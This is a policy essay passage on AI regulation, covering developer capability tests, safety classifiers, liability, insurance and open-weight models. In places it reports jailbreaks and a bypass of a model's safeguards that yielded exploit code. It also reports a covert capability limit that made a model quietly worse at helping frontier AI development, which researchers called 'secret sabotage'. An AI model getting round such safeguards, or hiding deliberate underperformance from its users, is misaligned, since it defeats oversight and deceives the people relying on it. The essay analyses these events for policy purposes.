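Software can fail the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the company Epic meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help when the doctor hasn't yet noticed the infection.

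Engineers also recognise "particular risks", failures whose effects spread far beyond the part that failed. When an aircraft engine bursts, for example, the debris can cut power, fuel and hydraulic lines. McDermid and colleagues suggest treating the capabilities that Google DeepMind tests for, such as helping to make biological weapons, as particular risks. They would leave AI on ships to the shipping regulator, which has neither the legal power nor the capacity to look beyond shipping, and have a national AI regulator deal with risks that cut across industries. This would combine rules on uses with some oversight of models.

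"Regulate uses, not models" also merges three questions about these wider risks: whether anybody can measure a model's dangerous capabilities before people use it, whether the developer can prevent misuse, and whether the law should require developers to do either. Even if both are possible, it does not follow that the law should require them.

### What developers' tests measure

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block help in certain fields. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of vetted organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release of a model this capable, and had restricted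 the model's predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes tests of the model for biological and chemical dangers, mostly using a version without the usual safeguards. In one trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked on novel chemical agents with the model's help, while three others had only the internet. The chemists with the model did significantly better. The trial was a direct attempt to measure marginal risk, but it had only ten participants.

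Another exercise used a harmless task as a substitute for weapons work. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams, which suggests that the model made up for missing expertise. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team worked without the model to test that estimate.

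These tests partly address Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that an OpenAI study measured only whether a model helped people find information, when an attacker also needs a laboratory, reagents and equipment. Anthropic's testers looked at the whole process, including how to obtain materials without attracting attention, and found the model useful there too. But they assessed only written plans, and the model could not solve some practical problems with the chemical attacks, such as scaling up production.

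Anthropic concluded that it should treat the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. It judged that the model could not yet replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, but admitted that this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

Hacking is easier to test, because a model can attack a practice system and the attack either works or fails. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, on tests of skills such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). So developers can measure some dangerous capabilities in advance, though only roughly for biology. The harm a capability leads to still depends on who gets access to it and how well others have prepared.

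### How well the safeguards worked

*Position* (2026), a paper on controlling AI capabilities, distinguishes three kinds of safeguard: filtering the training data, altering the weights, and placing guards around a model's inputs, outputs and actions. It recommends combining them because they fail in different ways. For example, a model that never trained on dangerous facts might still infer them from harmless ones.

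Fable 5's main new safeguards were of the last kind. Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier detects one, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Strictly speaking, this supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because Anthropic judged the same weights fit for the public with the classifiers and unfit without them. But it doesn't support regulating only users and deployers, because the developer builds and runs the classifiers.

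In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks when nobody tried to evade the classifiers. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours trying to evade them without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible, and hopes to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch in time. The classifiers also wouldn't protect a model whose weights were stolen, and Anthropic concedes in the system card that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of stealing them.

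Another safeguard is to monitor accounts, which Narayanan and Kapoor expected to work better than refusals because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and may know about an attack that has already happened. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic gave no figures in its announcement for how many attackers this catches, so there is less evidence for monitoring than for the classifiers. Monitoring is also less useful against a bioterrorist whose account is closed only after an attack than against a fraudster who can be stopped after his first hundred emails and before the next ten thousand.

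### What the safeguards cost honest users

At launch, the classifiers interrupted fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but they heavily affected a few professions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had said certainty would require. Anthropic gives much the same reason they did, that harmful and beneficial research can look alike. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen.

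In August the company retrained the classifier and cut these interruptions by about 85 percent. This mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology and drug development.

Security workers had similar trouble. Two practitioners writing for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reported that they "rapidly hit a wall" when they tried the model on their own work. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, objects that sending such requests to weaker models makes it harder for startups and independent researchers to innovate for defenders.

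TheZvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, replies that without a fallback to the weaker model in 5 percent of cases, users would have had the weaker model all the time. This is a good answer if Anthropic would otherwise have held the new model back for weeks or months, as it says. It is a less persuasive defence of a law requiring every developer to use such filters, since some would otherwise have released their models without them.

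Developers can block fewer legitimate requests if they have context that the model lacks. Anthropic lets vetted security organisations use Mythos 5, and it has set up a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that a request alone often doesn't reveal its purpose, but a developer can also ask for information that is harder to fake, such as a virologist's employer. The drawbacks are that scientists have to identify themselves and that a private company decides who qualifies.

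The launch also showed how a developer can misuse that power. Fable 5 initially had a hidden safeguard that made it less effective at helping people develop frontier language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company stopped hiding the safeguard after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff", and thinks it should have dropped this category of refusals altogether. Anthropic kept the restriction. It said it worried that the model would speed up less careful developers, but those developers are also its competitors.

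### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both versions of the model. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone, including the defenders who relied on Mythos 5.

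Anthropic argued in its defense that the bypass added little marginal risk. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models such as Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. The bypass was real, but on this evidence it gave an attacker almost nothing new. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

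Marginal risk is the right measure for a single bypass or release, but it depends on the baseline. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the last. After ten releases the chance has risen by ten points, though each developer can truthfully say it added only one. SB 1047 avoided this problem by leaving other covered models out of the baseline. Anthropic's defence relied partly on a comparison with rival frontier models, but the result for Haiku suggests that it would also have held up against a stricter baseline.

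The answer also changes over time. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws automatically, but substantial risk when used to produce sexual images without consent. By June 2026 Anthropic considered the ability to find and exploit software flaws the main reason for restricting Mythos 5. Low marginal risk is therefore a reason not to restrict a particular model, but the next model should still be tested.

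### Requiring tests and requiring refusals

A law could require developers to test their models and let outsiders check the results, without dictating what the models must refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor's own reasoning supports such a requirement. A developer that would rather not know how well its model can hack may not test it thoroughly unless required to, and defenders need the warning whether or not the developer wants to know. Anthropic published worrying results voluntarily, but other developers may not.

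The June suspension is another reason to settle the rules in advance. No agreed standard existed for how serious a bypass had to be before the government should act, and the measure it used stopped honest and dishonest users alike. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. The company also wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

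A legal duty to block particular requests would be harder to justify. The safeguards that Anthropic thought necessary in June were far too broad by August, and amending a statute takes longer than that. A regulator would also hear about successful attacks more often than about research the filters had prevented, so it would tend to keep the filters broad, whereas Anthropic has customers who complain about them. Its later model, Fable 5.1, had stronger hacking abilities and a wider safety margin against misuse, yet interrupted fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5 had at launch.

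But customers can also push a developer to block too little, since frustrated biologists could switch to a rival that blocks nothing. As a compromise between the two dangers, SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care but let them choose their safeguards.

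## Relying on existing law and penalties after harm

Opponents of duties on developers often argue that the harmful uses of AI are already illegal. In his essay for a16z, Perault argues that laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair business practices contain no exception for AI, so they still apply to a person who commits fraud with a chatbot. He thinks governments should concentrate on enforcing these laws, which may require giving prosecutors technical training to build cases and having agencies share what they learn about how people use AI to break the law. He would accept new laws if they respond to evidence of a risk and do more good than harm, including harm to competition.

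Perault complains in a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* that when he says "regulate use, do not regulate development", people hear "do not regulate". He also concedes in ITIF's *The Case for Smarter AI Regulation, With Matt Perault* that existing law might not be enough.

### What a16z proposes

a16z has since asked Congress, in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, to confirm that existing laws apply to AI and to have the Justice Department and other agencies work out where those laws fall short. It also wants agencies to get the money, staff and expertise to bring cases. Without those resources, a16z warns in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, liability rules become "paper tigers", and lawmakers will be tempted to regulate development because checking paperwork is easier than prosecuting harmful conduct.

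In January 2026 a16z published *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a discussion of the slogan. Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer and a former prosecutor, compared AI to malware. He said that US law punishes people who send malware to break into other people's computers, but not people who only write it, because security testers need similar code to find weaknesses. He also said that the FBI once had only a few specialist units that could examine a seized hard drive, but nearly every white-collar investigator now has forensic tools. He expects law enforcement to learn about AI in the same way. If existing law leaves gaps, he would fill them with laws that don't name a particular technology, since a law written around today's language models could be obsolete within about one generation of models.

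This history is encouraging for crimes that happen often. Investigators learned from thousands of cases, most of which did limited damage. They could not learn this way about a kind of attack that killed thousands of people the first time it happened. Some laws also apply before anyone uses a dangerous thing. In the United States, it is a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, even if nobody ever releases it.

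Existing law also covers developers, since tort law, under which injured people can sue, already applies to frontier developers by default, as an article in Lawfare points out. a16z wants to limit that liability. In its liability guide, the firm proposes presuming that users are responsible for what they prompt a model to produce, unless the developer is clearly at fault. It suggests that lawmakers consider caps on damages and a deadline for lawsuits that runs from a product's release. It also wants each defendant to pay only for its own share of the fault. a16z would therefore enforce existing law more strictly against users while relaxing it for developers.

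### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) compared making people pay for the harm they cause with making them follow safety rules beforehand. The threat of paying gives a company a reason to buy any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no official has to work out which precautions those are. Shavell identified four factors that decide which method is better, and they can be used to judge proposals to rely on penalties after AI causes harm.

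The first consideration is whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk. Liability looks better when the company does, because it can choose its precautions more sensibly, and rules look better when the regulator does. The second is whether the company could pay for all the harm, since it has little reason to worry about damages beyond what it owns. The third is whether it might escape a lawsuit, for example because the harm appears years later or victims cannot tell who caused it. The last is administrative cost. Courts deal only with accidents that happen, while a regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike.

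Shavell concluded that society is broadly right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and to directly regulate major hazards to health and the environment.

### Why the size of the injurer matters

Suppose a company's activity has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected loss is $10 million, and a $5 million precaution would remove the risk. Society would gain $5 million on average if the company bought it. But if the company has only $1 billion in assets, it can lose no more than that. Its own expected loss is only $1 million, so it will not spend $5 million on the precaution. It would need at least $5 billion in assets for the precaution to make financial sense.

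A careless individual with $100,000 faces an expected loss of just $100. Liability deters someone planning an attack even less, because he wants the harm to happen.

A laboratory with $100 billion could pay in full. If it expects victims to sue and win, its expected payment is the whole $10 million, and it will buy the precaution. If there is a 60 percent chance that the victims could not prove its model contributed to the harm, its expected payment drops to $4 million and the precaution is no longer worth buying.

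Some of a16z's proposals would have the same effect. With damages capped at $1 billion, the rich laboratory would have no more financial reason to be careful than the company with $1 billion in assets. Or suppose a court assigns 90 percent of the fault to a penniless attacker and 10 percent to the laboratory. If each pays only its own share, the laboratory pays $1 billion and the victims never see the other $9 billion. The firm's concern is that startups could be ruined by harm they only partly caused, which is reasonable. But the rule would weaken the laboratory's incentive most when the other wrongdoer cannot pay. (These sums leave out reputation, which may make a company more careful than the threat of damages would.)

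### Sexual images made without consent

Shavell's factors lead to different conclusions for different harms. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, with deepfakes among the subjects. A person who makes a fake nude image of a classmate may be anonymous and probably has little money, so a lawsuit often achieves nothing. The platform hosting the image is easier to find and better able to pay, and it learns about the problem when the victim complains. Requesting removal also costs much less than going to trial.

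The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 largely follows this logic and is close to what a16z recommends. Congress found a gap in the law and addressed it without regulating how models are built. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, whether real or deepfaked, without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove the images and any copies within 48 hours of a valid request (official notice in the Hays Post, 2026).

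There is little evidence so far of what the law has achieved. The removal duty took effect in May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month, according to Newsroom America (2026). In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) encouraged victims to report platforms that missed the deadline. Neither step shows how many images platforms have removed. Victims must also find an image before they can ask for its removal, so the duty can limit the spread of images but not prevent their creation.

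Minnesota has tried to act before harm occurs by prohibiting the "nudification" technology that makes such images. Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), a writer at Techdirt, thinks people should shun these apps, but he calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and thinks it is fairly clearly unconstitutional. So a law aimed at one harmful use can still put duties on a developer and be as hard to draft as a law on models.

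### Discriminatory hiring software

Employers can usually afford to pay damages for discrimination, and civil rights law applies to them whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The case began through unusual luck, when a rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and was offered an interview.

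Most applicants never find out how a hiring program scored them or the other applicants. Each has lost only a chance at one job, so few would sue even if they suspected something was wrong. Liability is therefore weak here mainly because employers avoid lawsuits, and a duty to check the software in advance could help.

New York City created such a duty in 2021. Its Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias. Critics say an employer can avoid the law by having a person give the software's recommendations even a cursory review. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who also criticised SB 1047, describes this objection in *The EU AI Act Is Coming to America*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional.

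Enforcing older laws can sometimes change the software itself. After the Justice Department accused Meta of discrimination in housing advertisements in 2022, the company paid the maximum legal penalty of about $115,000, a trivial sum for Meta. More usefully, it agreed to add a second program that rebalances who sees the advertisements. *Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey of seventy-five federal and state bills on AI discrimination, describes this remedy and sorts the bills by whether they prohibit a use, regulate the process, regulate a system's inputs, or regulate its outputs. Meta's remedy regulated outputs, and a court could measure whether it worked without understanding every step of the program.

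### Why use rules can be the heavier burden

Closing New York's loophole means covering software that only influences a decision, which makes the law more burdensome. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules on AI uses can be much more burdensome than rules on models because they cover far more companies and activities. Its main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025.

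The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to services or jobs. It defined "decision" broadly enough to include small steps towards a larger one. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a social media algorithm "decides" who sees a job advertisement, so an employer might have had to write an impact assessment before posting one. Their example is a small business, which the bill would have exempted, but a larger employer would have had the same problem.

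Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California Hold My Beer* that under an earlier draft, a single use with an unequal effect on a protected group could have forced a system off the market, even if nobody had intended to discriminate. In Hyperdimensional's *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, he called mandatory impact assessments perhaps the worst possible way to regulate AI, worse even than bills like SB 1047.

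Ball bases his estimate of what such state bills would cost on a European think tank's study of the EU's AI Act. The think tank expected compliance to add 5 to 15 percent to a company's AI spending, and 17 percent at most. The comparison is rough because the study concerned a different law and predates ChatGPT. Ball thinks general-purpose models could push the cost higher.

His point does not depend on the exact figure. If 100,000 employers each spent $2,000 on an assessment, the total would be $200 million, and ten frontier developers would have to spend $20 million each to match it. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten such firms in the United States, and they propose regulating companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

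The comparison shows that use rules are not necessarily less burdensome than rules for developers, but it doesn't show that rules for developers could replace them. Nobody can learn whether an employer's software rejects older women by testing whether a model can help design a virus. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some use rules may be warranted. Ball also thinks existing civil rights and consumer law can correct most algorithmic discrimination once somebody discovers it, a view close to Perault's.

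Ball's objection largely doesn't apply to a16z, because the firm also opposes impact assessments and wants to penalise the harmful act instead. "Regulate uses" can mean either punishing employers that discriminate or making every employer check its software first. Punishment costs innocent employers little but misses discrimination that nobody notices. Checks can find more of it, but every employer has to pay for them.

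### A mass-casualty attack

Liability is much less effective against a biological weapons attack. The attacker could not pay for the harm and may be beyond the reach of any court. The damages could also exceed everything a developer owns. A lawsuit against the developer might fail anyway, because victims would have to prove that its model made a difference to an attacker who had also used textbooks and perhaps other models. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on his own computer, the developer would have no record of his prompts.

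Administrative cost also favours setting rules before harm occurs, since a regulator would have only a few frontier developers to supervise. The only factor that partly favours penalties after harm is knowledge, because developers know their models better than officials do. Their greater knowledge is a reason to require tests rather than prescribe particular safeguards.

The firm has accepted part of this argument. Its roadmap suggests that a federal office test what models can do in areas such as chemical and biological attacks, and whether they can evade human control. It also suggests that lawmakers consider a mild rule for models themselves, which would require developers of all but the less powerful base models to disclose facts such as the release date, intended uses and supported languages.

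Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, said in the a16z discussion that lawmakers might have reason to regulate development if somebody showed that it could produce a system nobody could contain. In his view, nobody had shown such a risk, and lawmakers should first understand the marginal risk of AI compared with existing computer systems.

But that understanding has to come from testing the most capable models, ideally before release. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 produced some worrying evidence, but the company chose to run them and publish the results. Lawmakers who want evidence before they regulate development need a way to get it from less willing developers.

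### What insurance could repair

Insurance can restore a company's incentive to take precautions when it is too small to pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose the law required the company with $1 billion in assets to carry $10 billion of insurance. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $10 million without the precaution and almost nothing with it. Spending $5 million on the precaution would save the company almost $10 million in premiums.

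This works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place and can afford to pay $10 billion. It also requires liability, because a developer that would owe nothing after a disaster has no reason to buy insurance against one. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, agree that insurance gives private companies a reason to measure risk more accurately, but warn that it probably will not work alone.

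Catastrophes are also difficult to insure. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of millions of them, but they have no comparable record of disasters caused by AI. A deliberate attacker will not buy insurance, and a flaw in one popular model could produce claims from many customers at once. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a research memo, lists such correlated shocks among the problems that insurance leaves unsolved, though it concludes that insurance still improves the incentives of developers with little capital.

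### What stricter liability could repair

Making developers liable for more kinds of harm would help when the developers can pay and victims can prove their case. It makes the most sense when no criminal user is to blame. Ball has proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits over misuse, but according to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a LessWrong post on his proposal, he would still hold them liable if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people.

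For the largest harms, Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability can give worse incentives than negligence. He imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The risk is 2 percent unless the developer adopts one of three safety regimes:

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to society | Developer's expected loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
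| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, with cost and expected harm totaling $400 million. Under strict liability, however, the developer chooses the basic regime, because the regime's cost plus the developer's own expected loss is $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced regime and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

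Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing after a disaster. If courts regard the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer upgrades to it, as Ramakrishnan argues, because it costs $50 million in total, compared with $60 million for the basic regime. He also thinks negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but his figures do not support this if the developer considers only its expected costs. If courts required the comprehensive regime, the developer would do better to keep the basic one and risk bankruptcy, at an expected cost of $60 million, than to spend $200 million on the comprehensive one. A regulator could require the comprehensive regime in advance, if it knew enough to choose it.

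Ramakrishnan warns that liability also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, since a worrying test result can become evidence against them in court. Larger penalties could make this worse. He therefore thinks government bodies or neutral experts need the power to make sure developers investigate properly before harm occurs. To address part of the problem, a16z proposes legal protection for developers that promptly report their models' failures to an agency such as the FTC. This would encourage developers to report the failures they find, but would not require them to investigate.

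Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. For AI, a rule could set a minimum, such as testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, while the threat of a negligence suit would give developers a reason to act on dangers the regulator missed.

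## The burden on small and open-weight developers

A testing requirement that Google can easily meet could be a heavy burden for a company of seven people. Opponents of SB 1047 argued that rules on models favour big firms, which can afford lawyers, and hold back startups that might compete with them. They also argued that such rules would end open-weight releases, because developers cannot control what people do with the weights after downloading them.

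a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a conversation between Perault and his colleague Guido Appenzeller, gives an investor's version of the first complaint. Appenzeller describes a typical startup in the firm's portfolio as a few computer scientists with doctorates, a lot of computing power and nobody who knows any law. Writing an impact report would slow such a company down badly, he says, while Meta or Google "can hire an army of lawyers".

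He is right about the proportions. If compliance costs every covered developer $5 million a year, it takes up 5 percent of a $100 million annual budget but 0.05 percent of a $10 billion one. How much this matters depends on how small a company the law covers and how much compliance actually costs.

### How many companies the bill would have reached

SB 1047 would probably have covered no developers on the day Newsom vetoed it. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model known to pass the bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations. *SB 53 FAQs*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known to have trained models that large. It also cites expert estimates that a training run of that size would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars, so a model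 just over 10^26 operations could still have cost less than the bill's $100 million threshold.

Appenzeller objects that a $100 million threshold could still cover startups, since some that his firm backed had spent that much on training within 12 months. But he was discussing a New York bill that added up a company's spending on different models. SB 1047 counted each model separately, so a startup that trained four models for $25 million each would have had no duties under it.

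A startup trying to build a leading language model would still have crossed the threshold eventually, and a16z wants startups to compete at the frontier. The disagreement here is about more than where to set the threshold. If the danger comes from what a model can do, a ten-person team with a frontier model has as much reason to test it as Google does.

Some critics suspected that the large companies wanted the bill as a barrier against competitors. Wiener replied that they "have not been cheerleading for this bill", as Transformer's *Wiener* reported. Several of them opposed it, as did the AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM. Their opposition makes the critics' suspicion rather implausible, but it doesn't show that the bill was neutral between large and small firms, because a company may dislike even a rule that hurts its rivals more.

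### What compliance might have cost

A federal proposal from the same period gives a rough idea of the paperwork. Under President Biden's executive order on AI, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, notes that three industry groups called this estimate far too low, and that one technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company.

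Even the highest of these figures is less than 1 percent of $100 million. But the federal rule required only reports and answers to follow-up questions. SB 1047 would have added safety testing, protection against theft, an annual audit and the risk of a lawsuit, so it would have cost more, perhaps several times more.

Smaller businesses are more likely to bear the cost of rules on how they use data and automated decisions. Rinehart cites California state economists, who estimated that a risk assessment required by one such set of rules would cost a business $6,768 in the first year, or $354 million in total if all 52,326 businesses that the rules might cover had to write one.

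### Howard's case for regulating deployment

The complaint about open weights is harder to answer. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) proposed avoiding the problem altogether by regulating the deployment of AI systems but not the release of models. He defines release as giving other people a model's weights and the code that runs them, and deployment as building and running a system that uses them, such as ChatGPT. Deployment includes a developer's use of its own model inside the company, so Howard would regulate that too.

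His argument starts with how a model works. A short program (under 300 lines for Meta's Llama 3) combines the weights with numbers that represent the user's words, and produces more numbers. This output has no effect on the world until somebody connects it to something, such as a chat window, an email account or the controls of a machine. Whoever makes the connection can test the whole system, filter its inputs and outputs, and have a person supervise it. A developer that publishes its weights can do none of this for other people's copies.

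Howard also shows that outsiders can change a model with little extra training. Qwen 2, a Chinese open-weight model, answered that Taiwan had never been a country and that the detention camps in Xinjiang were a lie. Other developers then fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time. The new version, Dolphin, called Taiwan a sovereign state with a disputed status and described mass detention in the camps. Howard concludes that if developers must show a model to be safe before releasing it, they cannot release it at all, and everyone will have to buy access from the large companies.

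Howard is right that a model does nothing until someone runs it, but that doesn't settle who should have legal duties. The law controls who may have a vial of frozen virus, even though the virus does nothing until somebody thaws it. Publication is also the last decision about a model that its developer fully controls. Howard's rule would require anyone running a downloaded model to follow safety standards, including a bank and, in theory, a terrorist at home. He concedes that other developers could always remove an open-source system's safeguards, and that regulation of this kind can only define what is illegal. His proposal therefore has the same weakness against a mass-casualty attack as relying on criminal law.

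The Qwen example also doesn't fully support Howard's argument. Fine-tuning changed what the model would say about subjects it had probably already learned, which is easier than teaching a weak model to do something beyond its abilities. Before release, a developer can remove a model's refusals and test what it can do without them. If the modified model gives no real help with a weapon, there is little reason to hold it back. If it does, someone has to decide whether the benefits of publishing it are worth the risk. Howard lists several benefits: outside researchers can study the model's inner workings, smaller companies can compete, and Americans don't have to depend on Chinese models. These are good reasons to publish most models, but developers should still test them first.

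### Altered copies under the amended bill

Howard wrote in June 2024, when the bill was still changing. Under the 16 May version, a developer remained responsible for its model no matter how much someone else altered it, which Brookings counts among the real problems that critics found. Wiener then proposed shifting responsibility once fine-tuning used 25 percent of the computing power that trained the original model. The final bill shifted it once fine-tuning used 3 × 10^25 operations and cost $10 million.

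Neither version would have helped with a case like Dolphin. If a model took 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, 0.03 percent of that is 3 × 10^22 operations and about $30,000. That much computing is a thousandth of the final bill's threshold for fine-tuning, so the people who altered the model would have had no duties under the bill, and the original developer would have had to plan for such alterations.

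The amendments that protected startups did little for the developers whose models those startups build on. A startup could fine-tune a large open model for $9 million without any paperwork because the bill left the responsibility with whoever had published the model. A legislature can divide the responsibility differently, but if it relieves both parties, nobody will be responsible for the altered copy.

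How much this would have deterred open releases depends on what the models could do. Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find it careless to publish a model with dangerous capabilities, however well the developer had trained it to refuse harmful requests. But a jury could reach the same conclusion under ordinary negligence law, so the bill would have added to the deterrent only to the extent that it went further than that law.

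*SB 1047*, an essay in the Accountable AI newsletter, supports open models but still describes these terms as reasonable, because Meta would have been responsible for safety practices on its own large model but not for versions run by others. This slightly understates what the bill required. Meta would not have had to shut those versions down, but before publishing the weights it would have had to take reasonable care over what those versions might do.

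### What Brookings thought the critics got wrong

Other complaints misrepresented the bill. Critics said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, which researchers at Caltech called virtually impossible. The draft at the time required "reasonable assurance", explicitly not full or practical certainty. Fei-Fei Li warned of harm to "budding coders", and a16z claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost. Brookings says that potentially the most widespread misrepresentation was that the bill applied directly to startups and academics.

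The fear that developers would have to shut down downloaded copies had some basis in the June draft. The draft limited the shutdown duty to altered copies that the developer controlled, but it also mentioned "a covered model" without that limit. The August amendments removed the ambiguity.

Brookings answers the claim that small developers had duties under the bill, but this doesn't show that the bill could not hurt them. A coder who builds on Meta's free models would be worse off if Meta stopped publishing its best ones, even if the bill placed no duties on her. Li's warning makes more sense as a worry about losing access to those models.

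### Evidence from startups and open releases since 2025

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models, so there should eventually be evidence of their effects as well as predictions. Appenzeller offers some early anecdotes. He says some founders have told him they will not expand to Europe for now because it is too complicated, and that the licences of some open models exclude users in the EU. He also says that open releases in the United States have slowed, partly because companies fear lawsuits.

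These reports deserve some weight because Appenzeller sits on the boards of such companies, but his firm also invests in them and campaigns against the rules. Europe regulates uses of AI as well as models, so a founder who avoids Europe may be avoiding either kind of rule. The slowdown is hard to attribute to laws regulating developers, because Howard already thought in June 2024 that the best Chinese open models were generally stronger than Llama 3, more than a year before California passed SB 53. A better test than Appenzeller's anecdotes would compare what developers released before and after each law, and compare companies just above its threshold with those just below.

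### Why compute thresholds age

Both complaints would matter less if lawmakers could reliably identify the few dangerous models. Compute thresholds once looked like a good way to do this. They were easy to apply, and CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that they automatically exempted small developers because the largest training runs cost so much. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could anticipate large training runs by tracking the resources they need, and could roughly predict the results from "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance depends on its size, data and computing power.

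This worked because most of a model's ability came from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained further to reason before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched o1 in both fields. Models of this kind also do better when they use more computation while answering a question, and a training threshold does not count that computation.

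Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Maldonado notes that New York's law originally covered distilled models, but that amendments in March 2026 removed that coverage.

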